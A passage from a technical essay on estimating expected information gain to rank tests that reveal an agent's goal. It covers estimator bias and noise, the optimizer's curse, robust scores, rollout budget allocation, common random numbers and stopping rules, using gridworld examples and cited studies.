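The same ceiling affects searches over continuous designs. In *On Estimating the Gradient of the Expected Information Gain*, Ao and Li (2024) prove that an estimate using the same M sampled goals for both loops misses at least half the EIG whenever M is at most e^(EIG/2). This follows from the estimate's ceiling of ln M. With ten goals, the result applies only to samples of three or fewer, but with an EIG of 20 nats it applies to samples of up to 22,000.

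Ao and Li also compared the designs that different methods chose. In one problem, the experimenter chooses 16 time points for measuring signalling proteins in a cell. A method that follows the gradient of the one-sample estimate found the best designs when the measurements were fairly noisy. When Ao and Li cut the noise variance a hundredfold, which raises the EIG, the same method found worse designs than one that uses a bound based on a trained network. The best method in the low-noise case estimates the gradient of the EIG from posterior samples, without estimating the EIG itself. This approach requires designs that vary continuously, so an evaluator choosing from a list of levels can't use it.

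### The chance of picking the better test

Noise can also change the order, and here more rollouts do help. Let s_a and s_b be the expected scores of two tests, V_a and V_b the variances of a single rollout's log ratio, and N the number of separate rollouts in each test. The difference between the two estimates is roughly normal, so

P(a scores higher) ≈ Φ( (s_a − s_b) · √N / √(V_a + V_b) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

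For the moved coin, V is 0.228, so the standard deviation is 0.48 nats per rollout, several times the EIG. Suppose a second test has an EIG of 0.10 nats and the same standard deviation, and both estimates are unbiased.

| Rollouts per test | Chance of ranking the moved coin first |
|---|---|
| 50 | 63% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 200 | 75% |
| 500 | 86% |
| 1,200 | 95% |

With many rollouts, a plug-in estimate has almost the same standard deviation, so these figures also apply approximately when the evaluator counts outcomes.

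The best test is harder to identify when the list of tests is long. If 199 other tests all have an EIG of 0.10 nats, 1,200 rollouts per test give only a little over a one-in-three chance that the moved-coin test ranks first, because the highest of the 199 estimates is usually far above its true value. About 5,200 rollouts per test would raise that chance to 95%.

*Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* (Huan and Marzouk, 2011) describes an early study in which Ryan used a Monte Carlo estimate of the EIG to compare a short list of experiments on material fatigue. Ryan concluded that the calculation would have to become about a hundred times more efficient to distinguish between these experiments.

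When the estimates are biased, the formula uses the biased scores. With 31 contrasts, test D's PCE score is 0.20 nats higher than test C's, although C has the higher expected information gain. The evaluator's chance of ranking C first is about 30% with ten rollouts per test, 6% with 100, and almost zero with 1,000.

### Comparing tests on the same goals

Dinkel and colleagues reduce the noise in a comparison by using the same sample of parameter values for every design. The effect of a value that gives every design a high score then cancels out when they subtract one design's score from another's. For each value they also average over 100 draws of the measurement noise, which adds almost no compute because most of it goes to running the model. An evaluator who has to train a policy for each goal is in a similar position, since further rollouts of a trained policy take comparatively little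 compute.

How much this saves depends on where the noise comes from. In the moved-coin test, the average log ratio is 0.138 nats for one goal and 0.127 for the other, so almost all the variance comes from the agent's random behaviour, and using the same goals in both tests would save almost nothing. In tests C and D, the policies are deterministic, so all the variance comes from which goals the evaluator draws. If she runs each of the 100 goals once in each test and computes the marginals exactly, no noise is left.

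Dinkel and colleagues use the bootstrap to judge whether a difference between two designs is real. They compute the difference for each parameter value, repeatedly draw samples of the same size from these differences with replacement, and record how often the sample average is positive. They use this share to estimate the probability that the first design is better and to decide which designs to drop from the list.

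The bootstrap measures noise but not bias. If the evaluator kept L at 31 and added more rollouts for tests C and D, the bootstrap confidence in the wrong order would keep rising. Dinkel and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their inner sample is the outer sample minus one value, so the bias shrinks along with the noise. At small sample sizes, however, they rely on the observation that the bias usually makes the estimated gaps between tests wider than the true ones, which they support with examples rather than a proof.

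### Why the winning score is too high

Even if every score is unbiased, the highest one is too high on average, because a test tends to rank first partly because it is good and partly because its score happened to be overestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

Suppose all 200 candidate tests have an EIG of 0.10 nats, and the evaluator scores each with 500 rollouts. With a standard deviation of 0.48 per rollout, each score has a standard error of 0.021. The highest of 200 independent normal values lies 2.75 standard errors above the mean on average, so the highest score averages 0.159 nats, nearly 60% above the true EIG. The overestimate is smaller when one test is clearly better than the rest, and larger when some scores are much noisier than others, because a noisier score is more likely to land far above its true value.

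Fresh rollouts correct the upward bias that comes from picking the test with the highest score. The evaluator chooses a test using all the rollouts she has, simulates 500 new ones in that test alone, and reports only the new estimate, which is unaffected by luck in the first set. This does not remove the estimator's own bias or improve the choice of test. If she rescored the top ten tests and picked the highest new score, that score would again be too high, though by less.

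An audit in another field shows that the effect can be large and that a correction can easily go wrong. In *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain*, Bae (2026) examined neural networks that plan short routes through 100 points. Such a network makes many attempts at each problem and keeps the shortest route. Bae asked how much shorter the routes would be if harder problems received more attempts, with the total number of attempts unchanged. The usual method uses the same stored routes to decide how to divide the attempts and to measure the benefit.

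For three networks, this method gave estimated improvements of 2.2% to 2.6%. When Bae planned on half of the routes and measured on the other half, the estimates fell to between 0.2% and 0.5%, and the original version of August 2026 concluded that no gain was detectable. A correction notice of November 2026 withdrew that conclusion. Exact calculations put the true gains between 1.1% and 1.6%. The same-sample estimates were 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points too high because the plans were partly fitted to noise in the routes used to measure them. The split-sample estimates were too low because the plans were based on only half of the routes, which give different estimates from the full set.

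An evaluator who splits her existing rollouts in half faces a similar problem, because she chooses a test using only half the data. Running new rollouts of the chosen test avoids this with little extra work. Bae's results also show that selection distorts small differences the most. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar problems, the gains for two of the networks were 12% to 14% whichever way he measured them.

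### Waiting until the bounds separate

A cautious evaluator can rank a test first only when the lower bound on its expected information gain is above the upper bound for every other test. This rule protects her from bias as well as noise. For tests C and D with 31 contrasts, the lower bound for C is 0.87 nats and its upper bound is infinite, so she would correctly leave the two tests unranked.

This approach takes many more rollouts. Suppose she has to sample the goals for both the moved coin and its rival, and uses ten contrasts. The PCE lower bound for the moved coin averages 0.121 nats, and the NMC upper bound for the rival is about 0.110, so the biases shrink the gap from 0.0325 to 0.011. If she also allows 1.96 standard errors on each side for noise, the bounds typically separate only after about 29,000 rollouts per test. With 100 contrasts, the gap is 0.030 and about 3,800 rollouts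 are enough.

Bias accounts for only part of the rollouts needed. Requiring two separate intervals not to overlap is also stricter than testing whether the difference is positive. With exact marginals, separating the intervals takes about 3,300 rollouts per test, while testing the difference takes about 1,700. If the evaluator has a list of the possible goals, she should compute the marginals exactly and test the difference. Separated bounds are more useful when she cannot remove the bias, as with a continuous space of goals.

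With 200 tests, she also needs wider margins to allow for the many comparisons.

### Robust scores

Go and Isaac first give a different reason to distrust a ranking, which is that it may depend on the exact prior. Their example compares two blood tests for a disease. Test A almost never misses the disease but gives a false alarm for half of healthy patients. Test B is wrong for 18.4% of patients with the disease and 18.4% of those without it. If the prior probability of disease is 50%, both tests have an EIG of 0.216 nats. At 60%, A has the higher EIG (0.223 nats against 0.208), and at 40%, B does (0.208 against 0.195).

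Sampling goals from the prior has a similar effect to changing the prior. If the evaluator draws 20 goals from an even prior over two goals, she gets at least 12 of one kind about half the time. An estimate that uses such a sample in place of the prior then ranks the tests as if the prior were 60:40 or more uneven. If the possible goals are listed, she can avoid this error by using their known prior weights.

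Go and Isaac propose ranking experiments by a *robust EIG*. Let D(g) be the divergence of goal g's outcomes from the mixture of all goals, so that the ordinary EIG is the average of D(g) over the prior. The robust version is the lowest average that any prior q could give, where q may differ from the original prior p by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε:

robust EIG = min over q with KL(q ‖ p) ≤ ε of Σ_g q(g) · D(g)

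The minimum is easy to compute because the mixture stays fixed at its original value. Go and Isaac show that computing the minimum reduces to a search over a single number λ, using values of D(g) that the evaluator has already estimated.

For test C, D(g) is 4.61 nats for 21 goals and 0.24 for the rest. With ε = 0.01, the worst prior lowers the total probability of the 21 goals from 21% to about 15%, and the robust EIG is 0.91 nats. In test D all the divergences are nearly equal, so the robust EIG stays at 1.10. The robust score therefore ranks D above C, as PCE did with too few contrasts, but here that ranking is intended. An evaluator who trusts her prior should still choose C.

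Go and Isaac also use the calculation to repair estimates with too few inner samples. Taking a minimum gives less weight to the largest terms, which are often the ones that an upper bound such as variational nested Monte Carlo has overestimated. For lower bounds they take a maximum instead. They tried this with 30 inner samples on the A/B test and the preference problem described earlier, and on the choice of times for blood samples:

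- In the A/B test, ε = 0.1 improved the scores of badly overestimated designs and left the others nearly unchanged. Without the repair, at least 100 inner samples were necessary.
- In the preference problem, ε = 0.01 tightened the bounds. At ε = 0.1 they crossed, with the supposed lower bound above the true EIG and the supposed upper bound below it. The bound based on a trained network had found the right design before the repair and found a different one after it.
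- In the blood-sampling problem, the bounds also crossed at ε = 0.1, but the repair brought the trained network's estimate close to the truth.

The right ε therefore depends on the problem, and the evaluator would need to know the true EIG to choose it. After the repair, the estimates are no longer guaranteed bounds, so non-overlapping ranges don't prove that one test has a higher EIG than another. Drawing more inner samples is safer when that is feasible.

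Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, let the outcome probabilities vary as well as the prior. They imagine an opponent who may change the whole model, within a limit, to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The resulting score is Sibson's α-mutual information, which for a list of outcomes is

I_α(t) = α/(α − 1) · log Σ_y ( Σ_g p(g) · p(y | g, t)^α )^(1/α)

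The number α lies between 0 and 1. The score approaches the EIG as α approaches 1. As α approaches 0, the opponent becomes so powerful that every score falls to zero. At α = 0.5, test C scores 0.47 nats and test D scores 1.10 nats, which favors D much more strongly than the previous calculation did.

This score usually needs a nested estimate too. To control the error, Abdulsamad and colleagues derive lower bounds that hold with high probability, but the bounds apply to an average over designs, weighted by the probability that the experimenter randomly picks each one. The evaluator also has to set α in advance to reflect how far she trusts her model, because she cannot determine this from simulated rollouts.

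### How far wrong the choice can be

If every test's estimated EIG is within e of its true EIG, the test with the highest estimate has a true EIG at most 2e below the best. The gap can be this large because the chosen test's estimate may be e too high and the best test's estimate e too low. If the best test's true EIG is more than 2e above every other test's, it will also have the highest estimate and be chosen.

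*Stability estimates for the expected utility in Bayesian optimal experimental design* provides such a limit for experimenters who use approximate outcome probabilities, as an evaluator does with partly trained policies. It measures the error of the approximation by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, averaged over the prior. Under some technical conditions, the largest error in the EIG across all designs is at most a constant times the square root of that divergence. A linear example shows that this square-root rate cannot be improved in general.

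A second theorem shows that, as the approximation improves, the chosen design may switch between several candidates, but any design it settles on is a true optimum. For a list of tests, this means the evaluator will eventually choose a best one. The theorem does not establish how good the policies must be before that happens, and neither result covers the noise from a limited number of rollouts.

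PCE gives a lower bound on EIG, so choosing the test with the highest PCE score limits the evaluator's loss when noise is negligible. The chosen test's EIG is at least as high as its score, which is at least as high as the best test's score. The loss therefore cannot exceed the amount by which PCE underestimates the best test's EIG. For tests C and D this limit is 0.29 nats, and the actual loss is 0.055 nats, or 5% of the available information. Ranking by upper bounds gives no such limit, because the chosen test's EIG can be far below its score.

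Noise alone also causes a fairly small expected loss, because it mostly swaps the ranking of tests that are about equally good. The expected loss is the difference in EIG multiplied by the chance of choosing the wrong test. For two tests with the moved coin's standard deviation and 100 rollouts each, it never exceeds about 0.011 nats, however far apart their EIGs are.

The order matters even less if the evaluator intends to run both tests on the real agent, because she ends up with the same posterior whichever comes first, as long as the agent's behavior in the two tests is independent given its goal. If simulation takes a lot of compute and the real agent is quick to run, she may learn more by running two closely ranked tests than by working out which is better.

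## Dividing a rollout budget among tests and goals

If an evaluator divides a fixed number of rollouts equally among tests, most of the rollouts will go to tests that are clearly not the best. She can usually do better by giving more rollouts to the close contenders, balancing the number of goals against the number of rollouts per goal, and reusing each rollout.

### Choosing starting squares in a gridworld

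The most direct evidence comes from the first paper by Bajgar and colleagues, in which the starting squares are the tests and the unknown rewards correspond to goals. They used two environments, the 6 × 6 grid with the jail (10 random sets of rewards) and a 7 × 7 grid in which every square had its own random reward (16 random instances).

To score a square, the learner sampled 20 reward functions from its current posterior and simulated two demonstrations for each, which makes 40 rollouts per square. The larger grid has 49 squares, so it needs 1,960 rollouts before each real demonstration. The baselines were random choice, the entropy of the predicted actions, the entropy of the Q-values (the future rewards that determine the expert's actions), and the EIG of a single action. In both grids, using the EIG of a whole demonstration left less uncertainty about the rewards than the baselines did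 and led to better apprentice policies. Q-value entropy beat random choice early on in the first grid but fell behind it later, and it had no advantage in the second.

Bajgar and colleagues also tried an upper-confidence-bound rule, which sends more rollouts to promising squares:

1. Simulate a fixed number of demonstrations from every square.
2. Treat each log ratio as a noisy measurement of the square's EIG, and combine the measurements with a normal prior to get a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each square.
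3. Simulate another demonstration from the square with the highest μ + 3σ, and update its μ and σ.
4. Repeat step 3 until the budget runs out.

A square therefore gets more rollouts if its score is high or still uncertain. In the random grid, uniform allocation needed about twice the budget to match this rule. With equal budgets, scoring took 6.6 seconds per step with the rule and 6.2 with uniform allocation, and drawing reward functions from the posterior added 20 seconds to both. If scoring time grows in proportion to the budget, uniform allocation would need about 32 seconds per step to match the rule, which takes about 27.

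The rule reduces noise but not bias. The learner estimates the marginal from the same 20 reward functions, including the one that generated the rollout, so no score can exceed ln 20 = 3.00 nats. Extra demonstrations from these 20 functions do not raise this limit, and the rule will concentrate them on whichever square has the highest biased score.

### Comparison with older selection rules

Bajgar and colleagues' August 2025 follow-up added two older rules for requesting single actions. The rule from Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) selects the state where the expert's action probabilities are most uncertain. ActiveVaR, from Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), selects the state from which the current apprentice policy might lose the most reward, as measured by a high percentile of the possible loss.

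In an 8 × 8 random grid, the EIG rules beat every earlier rule except ActiveVaR, which roughly matched them. In a 10 × 10 grid with only two possible starting squares, ActiveVaR was again about as good as the plain EIG rules. Another version of PAC-EIG weights each square by how often the apprentice would visit it. This version did much better than the unweighted one because it concentrated on relevant squares, and it reached zero regret by step 50.

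ActiveVaR can still select a poor query. Suppose an agent first chooses between rewards of +2 and −2, then between +10 and −10, without knowing which action gives which reward. Future rewards are discounted by 10% per step. ActiveVaR selects the first choice to query because the possible loss from there is 2 + 9 = 11, compared with 10 from the second. If the agent is equally likely to start at either choice, the expected loss is 10.5. Learning the first answer reduces it to 9.5, while learning the second reduces it to 1. ActiveVaR also needs an apprentice policy whose losses matter, and an evaluator who only wants to identify a goal does not have one.

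### Spending more on close contenders

Suppose the evaluator has 200 tests. The moved coin has an EIG of 0.1325 nats, nine others have 0.10, and the remaining 190 have 0.03. Each test's log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.48 nats, and the estimates are unbiased. If she divides 100,000 rollouts equally, each test gets 500, and the moved coin ranks first only about 51% of the time.

*Successive elimination* drops tests as soon as they are clearly worse than the leader:

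1. Run a batch of rollouts in every remaining test.
2. Compute each score and a margin of error around it.
3. Drop every test whose score plus margin is below the leader's score minus margin.
4. Repeat until one test is left or the budget runs out.

The margins must allow for the number of tests and the number of times she checks. With 200 tests and ten rounds, a margin of about 4.2 standard errors keeps the chance of any score falling outside its margin below 5%. A weak test then typically drops out after about 1,550 rollouts and a rival after about 15,400. She uses about 450,000 rollouts in total, compared with 3.1 million if she ran every test until the last rival dropped out.

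*Optimal computing budget allocation* starts from a fixed budget and tries to maximize the chance of choosing the best test. Let d_i be the gap between test i and the leader, and s_i the standard deviation of its log ratio. For the tests other than the leader, the number of rollouts n_i should be proportional to (s_i / d_i)². The leader b gets

n_b = s_b · √( Σ_i n_i² / s_i² )

where the sum runs over the other tests. The leader gets many rollouts because its score enters every comparison.

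| | Equal shares | Optimal allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Moved coin | 500 | 10,500 |
| Each of 9 rivals | 500 | 3,200 |
| Each of 190 weak tests | 500 | 320 |
| Chance of choosing the moved coin | 51% | 98% |

The 98% is optimistic because the evaluator does not know the gaps in advance. She has to estimate them from a pilot run and recompute the shares after each batch. After 50 rollouts per test, the standard error of a score is 0.068 nats, about twice the gap between the moved coin and its rivals. A good test that scores low early on by chance could therefore get too few rollouts to correct the error, so it is safer to give every test a minimum share in the early rounds.

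### More goals or more rollouts per goal

When the space of goals is continuous, the evaluator also has to decide how many goals to draw. Suppose she draws G goals and runs n rollouts for each. The variance of her estimate is approximately

V_between / G + V_within / (G · n)

V_between is the variance of the goals' average log ratios, and V_within is the average variance among rollouts of the same goal. If the total number of rollouts is fixed at G · n, for G goals with n rollouts each, using more goals reduces V_between's contribution to the estimate's variance and leaves V_within's contribution unchanged. It also reduces the bias if the goals serve as each other's contrasts. One rollout per goal is therefore best when new goals take no extra work.

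Bajgar and colleagues generally kept 50 reward functions from each posterior sample and had already computed their Q-values. They could have used 40 of them with one demonstration each instead of 20 with two. This would have roughly halved the bias and raised the ceiling from 3.00 to 3.69 nats with the same number of rollouts, but each rollout would have needed twice as many probability calculations.

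More rollouts per goal make sense when each goal needs its own policy and policies take a lot of work. If obtaining a policy takes as much computation as c rollouts, the variance for a given amount of computation is lowest at

n = √( c · V_within / V_between )

In the moved-coin test, V_within is about 8,900 times V_between, so n would be about 94 even at c = 1. This formula ignores the bias, which depends on the number of goals, so she should treat the result as an upper limit.

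If there are only a few candidate goals, the experimenter can run rollouts for every goal and weight the results by the goals' prior probabilities. The estimate is then least noisy when each goal's number of rollouts is proportional to its prior probability times the standard deviation of its log ratio.

### Counting each rollout for every goal

The plain log ratio uses only the goal that produced the rollout, although the evaluator has already computed the rollout's probability under every listed goal. She can use them all by scoring an outcome y as

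Σ_g p(g | y, t) · log( p(g | y, t) / p(g) )

The information gained from an outcome is the divergence of the posterior from the prior, and its average over outcomes is the expected information gain (EIG). In *Mean-Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, Shen and Huan (2026) use this divergence to measure how much the information from an experiment varies between outcomes.

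In the moved-coin test, this score is 0.107 nats if the agent takes the coin and 0.163 if it does not. Its standard deviation is 0.028 nats, compared with 0.477 for the plain log ratio, so the variance is about 290 times lower. For deterministic policies, such as those in tests C and D of the previous section, this score is identical to the plain log ratio and so does not reduce the variance.

The evaluator can also reuse her 100,000 stored rollouts for the whole series of tests. The outcome of a real test changes the weights of the listed goals but not what each policy does in each test, so she can recompute every score with the new weights.

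A further possibility is to reuse one goal's rollouts in place of running another goal's policy. A rollout τ from goal g can stand in for one from goal g′ if she gives it the weight

w = Π_i π_g′(a_i | s_i) / π_g(a_i | s_i)

The average weight is 1, but the weights soon become extremely uneven. Suppose she reuses the coin-seeker's rollouts for the right-seeker, and at each fork the coin-seeker turns towards the coin with probability 0.8 and the right-seeker with probability 0.3. The average squared weight is 0.3²/0.8 + 0.7²/0.2 = 2.56 for one fork, about 110 after five forks, and about 12,000 after ten. By the usual rule of thumb, about 12,000 reused rollouts of ten forks each provide as much information as one rollout of the right-seeker itself.

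Pooling the rollouts of all the goals avoids these extreme weights. If each goal generates a share of the pool equal to its prior probability, a pooled rollout gets the weight p(τ | g) / p(τ) for goal g, which cannot exceed 1/p(g). The pool is then at least as useful for goal g as g's own rollouts. For long rollouts it is rarely much more useful, because few rollouts from other goals resemble those from g.

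### Common random numbers

In a simulation, a random number between 0 and 1 determines each action. When the evaluator compares two tests, she can use the same random numbers in both, as well as the same goals, so that much of the effect of an unusual sequence of numbers cancels.

Suppose that in a rival test, a coin-seeker still gets the coin with probability 0.8, but a right-seeker gets it with probability 0.35 instead of 0.3. The rival test's EIG is 0.108 nats. If both tests use the same uniform random number between 0 and 1, and the agent gets the coin when that number is below its probability, coin-seekers always have the same outcome in both tests, and right-seekers have different outcomes only 5% of the time.

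| Method | Rollouts per test to rank the moved coin first 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| Plain log ratios, separate random numbers | about 1,900 |
| Plain log ratios, common random numbers | about 110 |
| Scores that use every goal, separate random numbers | about 10 |

With two outcomes of known probability, she could compute both EIGs exactly, so the table only illustrates how much each method can save.

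Common random numbers help only if the same number has a similar effect in both tests. If two levels have different layouts, the same number may move an agent towards the coin in one and into a wall in the other. The noise then does not cancel and may even grow.

Shen and Huan tested common random numbers in a search for the best experiments. Their criterion was the EIG minus a penalty for variable results. When the search had to choose two design values together, it found the best pair with common random numbers but struggled to find it without them. Common random numbers shifted the estimates slightly, and this shift shrank as the samples grew. Because all the tests share one set of random numbers, an evaluator should repeat a close comparison with a new set.

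### Cheaper simulations

Some simulations take much less computation than others, for example because they use a smaller model, a shorter planning horizon or a simplified environment. Replacing the full simulation with a cheap one would add an error that more rollouts cannot remove. Coons and Huan (2025), in *A Multi-fidelity Estimator of the Expected Information Gain*, avoid this error by using the cheap simulation only to reduce noise:

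score = A_full + α · ( B_many − B_few )

A_full is the average from a few full simulations, and B_few is the average from low-compute simulations with the same goals and random numbers. B_many is the average from many more low-compute simulations. B_few and B_many have the same expected value, so the correction adds no bias, however inaccurate the low-compute simulations are. If the full simulations happened to give high scores, the low-compute simulations with the same random numbers probably did too, and the correction lowers the result.

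The saving depends on the correlation r between the two kinds of simulation. Suppose a run of one kind takes 1% of the computation of a full run. With the best division of a fixed amount of computation, the variance is 28% of its usual value when r = 0.9, but 84% when r = 0.5. Coons and Huan report variances one to two orders of magnitude lower in a nonlinear benchmark and a problem from turbulent flow. They estimate the correlations from a pilot run, which takes additional computation.

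Their method has the same expected value as the full nested estimate, so it keeps the bias from the inner samples. Their formula also requires an invertible noise model, so that the random numbers can be recovered from the outcome. They can't be recovered from discrete actions, but the correction needs only a log ratio from each of the two simulations, run with the same goal and random numbers. A greater difficulty for agents is that one different action early in a rollout can send the simulations along different paths, which reduces their correlation.

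### Disagreement as a first screen

Before running any rollouts, the evaluator can check where the policies disagree about the next action. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, use disagreement to decide where a robot should lead a person whose goal it does not know. For each state s, they average the policies associated with each goal and add up the differences between every pair of goals:

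M(s) = Σ_{i<j} D( π_i(· | s), π_j(· | s) )

D can be any symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. A state is a "critical decision point" if M exceeds a chosen threshold. When the policies do not depend on earlier actions, a program can compute M for every state in advance.

Ghose and colleagues tried the idea in hide-and-seek and a cooking task with 30 possible meals. They report that the robot inferred people's goals earlier and more accurately than it did with the other methods they tested. The recipes allowed too many orders of actions to compare directly, so they trained a neural network on 10,000 action sequences per meal to predict the goal, and it was right for about 84% of held-out sequences. Their planner also gave weight to progress on the task, so the results do not measure how well disagreement alone ranks tests.

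For two equally likely goals, disagreement limits the EIG. Let d be the total variation distance between the two action distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The EIG of the next action is at most d · ln 2. If d is 0.1, the EIG is at most 0.069 nats, and the evaluator can safely drop the state if she is interested only in that action. A larger d gives a less precise estimate. At d = 0.5, the EIG can be anywhere from 0.131 to 0.347 nats.

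The sum over pairs can also mislead her in several ways:

- M ignores current beliefs. Suppose the evaluator has ruled out goals 3 and 4 but not 1 and 2. A state where only 1 and 2 share an action has five disagreeing pairs out of six and tells her nothing. A state where only goal 2 differs from the rest has three disagreeing pairs and settles the question.
- M favours divisions into a few large groups. Test D has 3,333 disagreeing pairs of goals and test C has 1,869, although C has the slightly higher EIG.
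- M looks at one action. In the moved-coin level both policies start by going right, so a screen of the first action would discard the test.

She can correct the first two errors by computing the EIG of the next action from the same probabilities, which takes little extra work. To correct the third, she has to run at least a few rollouts and see which states the agent reaches.

### How accurate the scores need to be

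Picking good tests can take far fewer samples than scoring every test accurately. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Casacuberta and Hardt, 2026) proves a similar result for medical and social programmes, where the task is to choose the K groups out of M that would benefit most from a treatment. Estimating every group's benefit to within ε takes on the order of M/ε² samples, but choosing K groups whose total benefit is within a fraction ε of the best possible can take only on the order of M/ε.

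The saving arises because rough estimates are enough to classify groups far above or below the cut-off, and confusing groups near the cut-off does little harm because their benefits are similar. Estimates accurate to about √ε are therefore sufficient. The proof requires that the benefits not cluster too densely in any short interval. Casacuberta and Hardt checked the result on data from five randomized trials, treating the estimates from all the data as the truth. In every trial, small subsamples led to nearly optimal choices, with even fewer samples than the theory predicted.

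The result applies better to shortlisting tests than to choosing a single one, because its constants depend on K/M. For 200 scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.05, the paper's formulas give the following accuracies.

| Tests to select | Accuracy required by the standard argument | Accuracy required by the new argument | Samples compared with the standard argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0125 | 0.048 | one-fifteenth |
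| 50 | 0.019 | 0.037 | about a quarter |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.0056 | about 20 times as many |

For a single test, the standard argument gives the better guarantee. The evaluator could still use coarse scores to drop half the tests on her list, then use the remaining rollouts on the rest.

Even then, the theory calls for caution because it assumes that more samples make each estimate accurate, which is false for an estimate with a fixed bias. It also adds up the benefits of the selected groups, whereas two similar tests may provide largely the same information. The 50 tests with the highest scores are good candidates for the next test, but they may not be the best 50 to run together.

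### When to stop simulating

The evaluator could stop when she is 95% sure which test is best, but if two tests are equally good she will probably never get there. A more practical rule is to stop when choosing the current leader would lose little information on average. Let d be the leader's estimated advantage over a rival and s the standard error of that difference. If she had no earlier opinion about the difference, the expected loss from choosing the leader is

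s · ( φ(z) − z · Φ(−z) ), with z = d / s

where φ is the normal density.

For example, if d and s are both 0.03 nats, there is a 16% chance that the rival is better, but the expected loss is only 0.0025 nats. With several rivals, the total expected loss is at most the sum of the expected losses for each one. If an evaluator instead stops when a confidence interval excludes zero, and checks it after every batch, she will stop on a false difference more often than the interval's stated error rate. She needs wider intervals, as in successive elimination.

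### Another rollout or another real test

The expected loss also limits how much further simulation can be worth. A second run of the moved coin with the real agent adds about 0.10 nats, which is 40 times the loss of 0.0025. If a real run uses as many resources as 1,000 rollouts, further simulation before the next choice is worth at most about 25 rollouts. If a real run takes an hour of a person's time and rollouts use very few resources, much more simulation is worthwhile.

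Bajgar and colleagues studied the case in which real demonstrations are hard to obtain, and found that the best kind of request depends on why. The learner gained more information from one whole demonstration than from one action in a single square. But it gained even more from about as many single actions as a demonstration contains when it chose the square for each one. Whole demonstrations are therefore preferable when setting up each request takes most of the expert's time.

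At the other extreme, a real run of a software agent may take no more computation than a rollout. The evaluator could then run all 200 tests on the agent once instead of using 100,000 rollouts to rank them. To update her beliefs, she would still need the probability of each observed outcome under each goal. If the policies supply action probabilities, then with ten goals this takes only ten calculations per run. If she can only sample outcomes, she has to simulate each test she uses, so skipping the ranking saves much less computation.

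More rollouts also cannot correct errors in the assumed policies. If a right-seeker would get the moved coin 35% of the time instead of 30%, the EIG is 0.108 nats instead of 0.1325. With plain log ratios, the standard error falls to the size of this difference after about 380 rollouts. After that, an evaluator who is unsure of the policy by five percentage points would do better to recompute the scores with other plausible policies, such as different values of β in a Boltzmann-rational policy. If the ranking of the tests changes, more rollouts of the original policies cannot show which ranking is correct.

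A real run can also reveal such an error. If the agent does something very unlikely under every listed goal, the evaluator has reason to doubt her policies or her list. Rollouts cannot reveal the error this way, because they come from the same policies.
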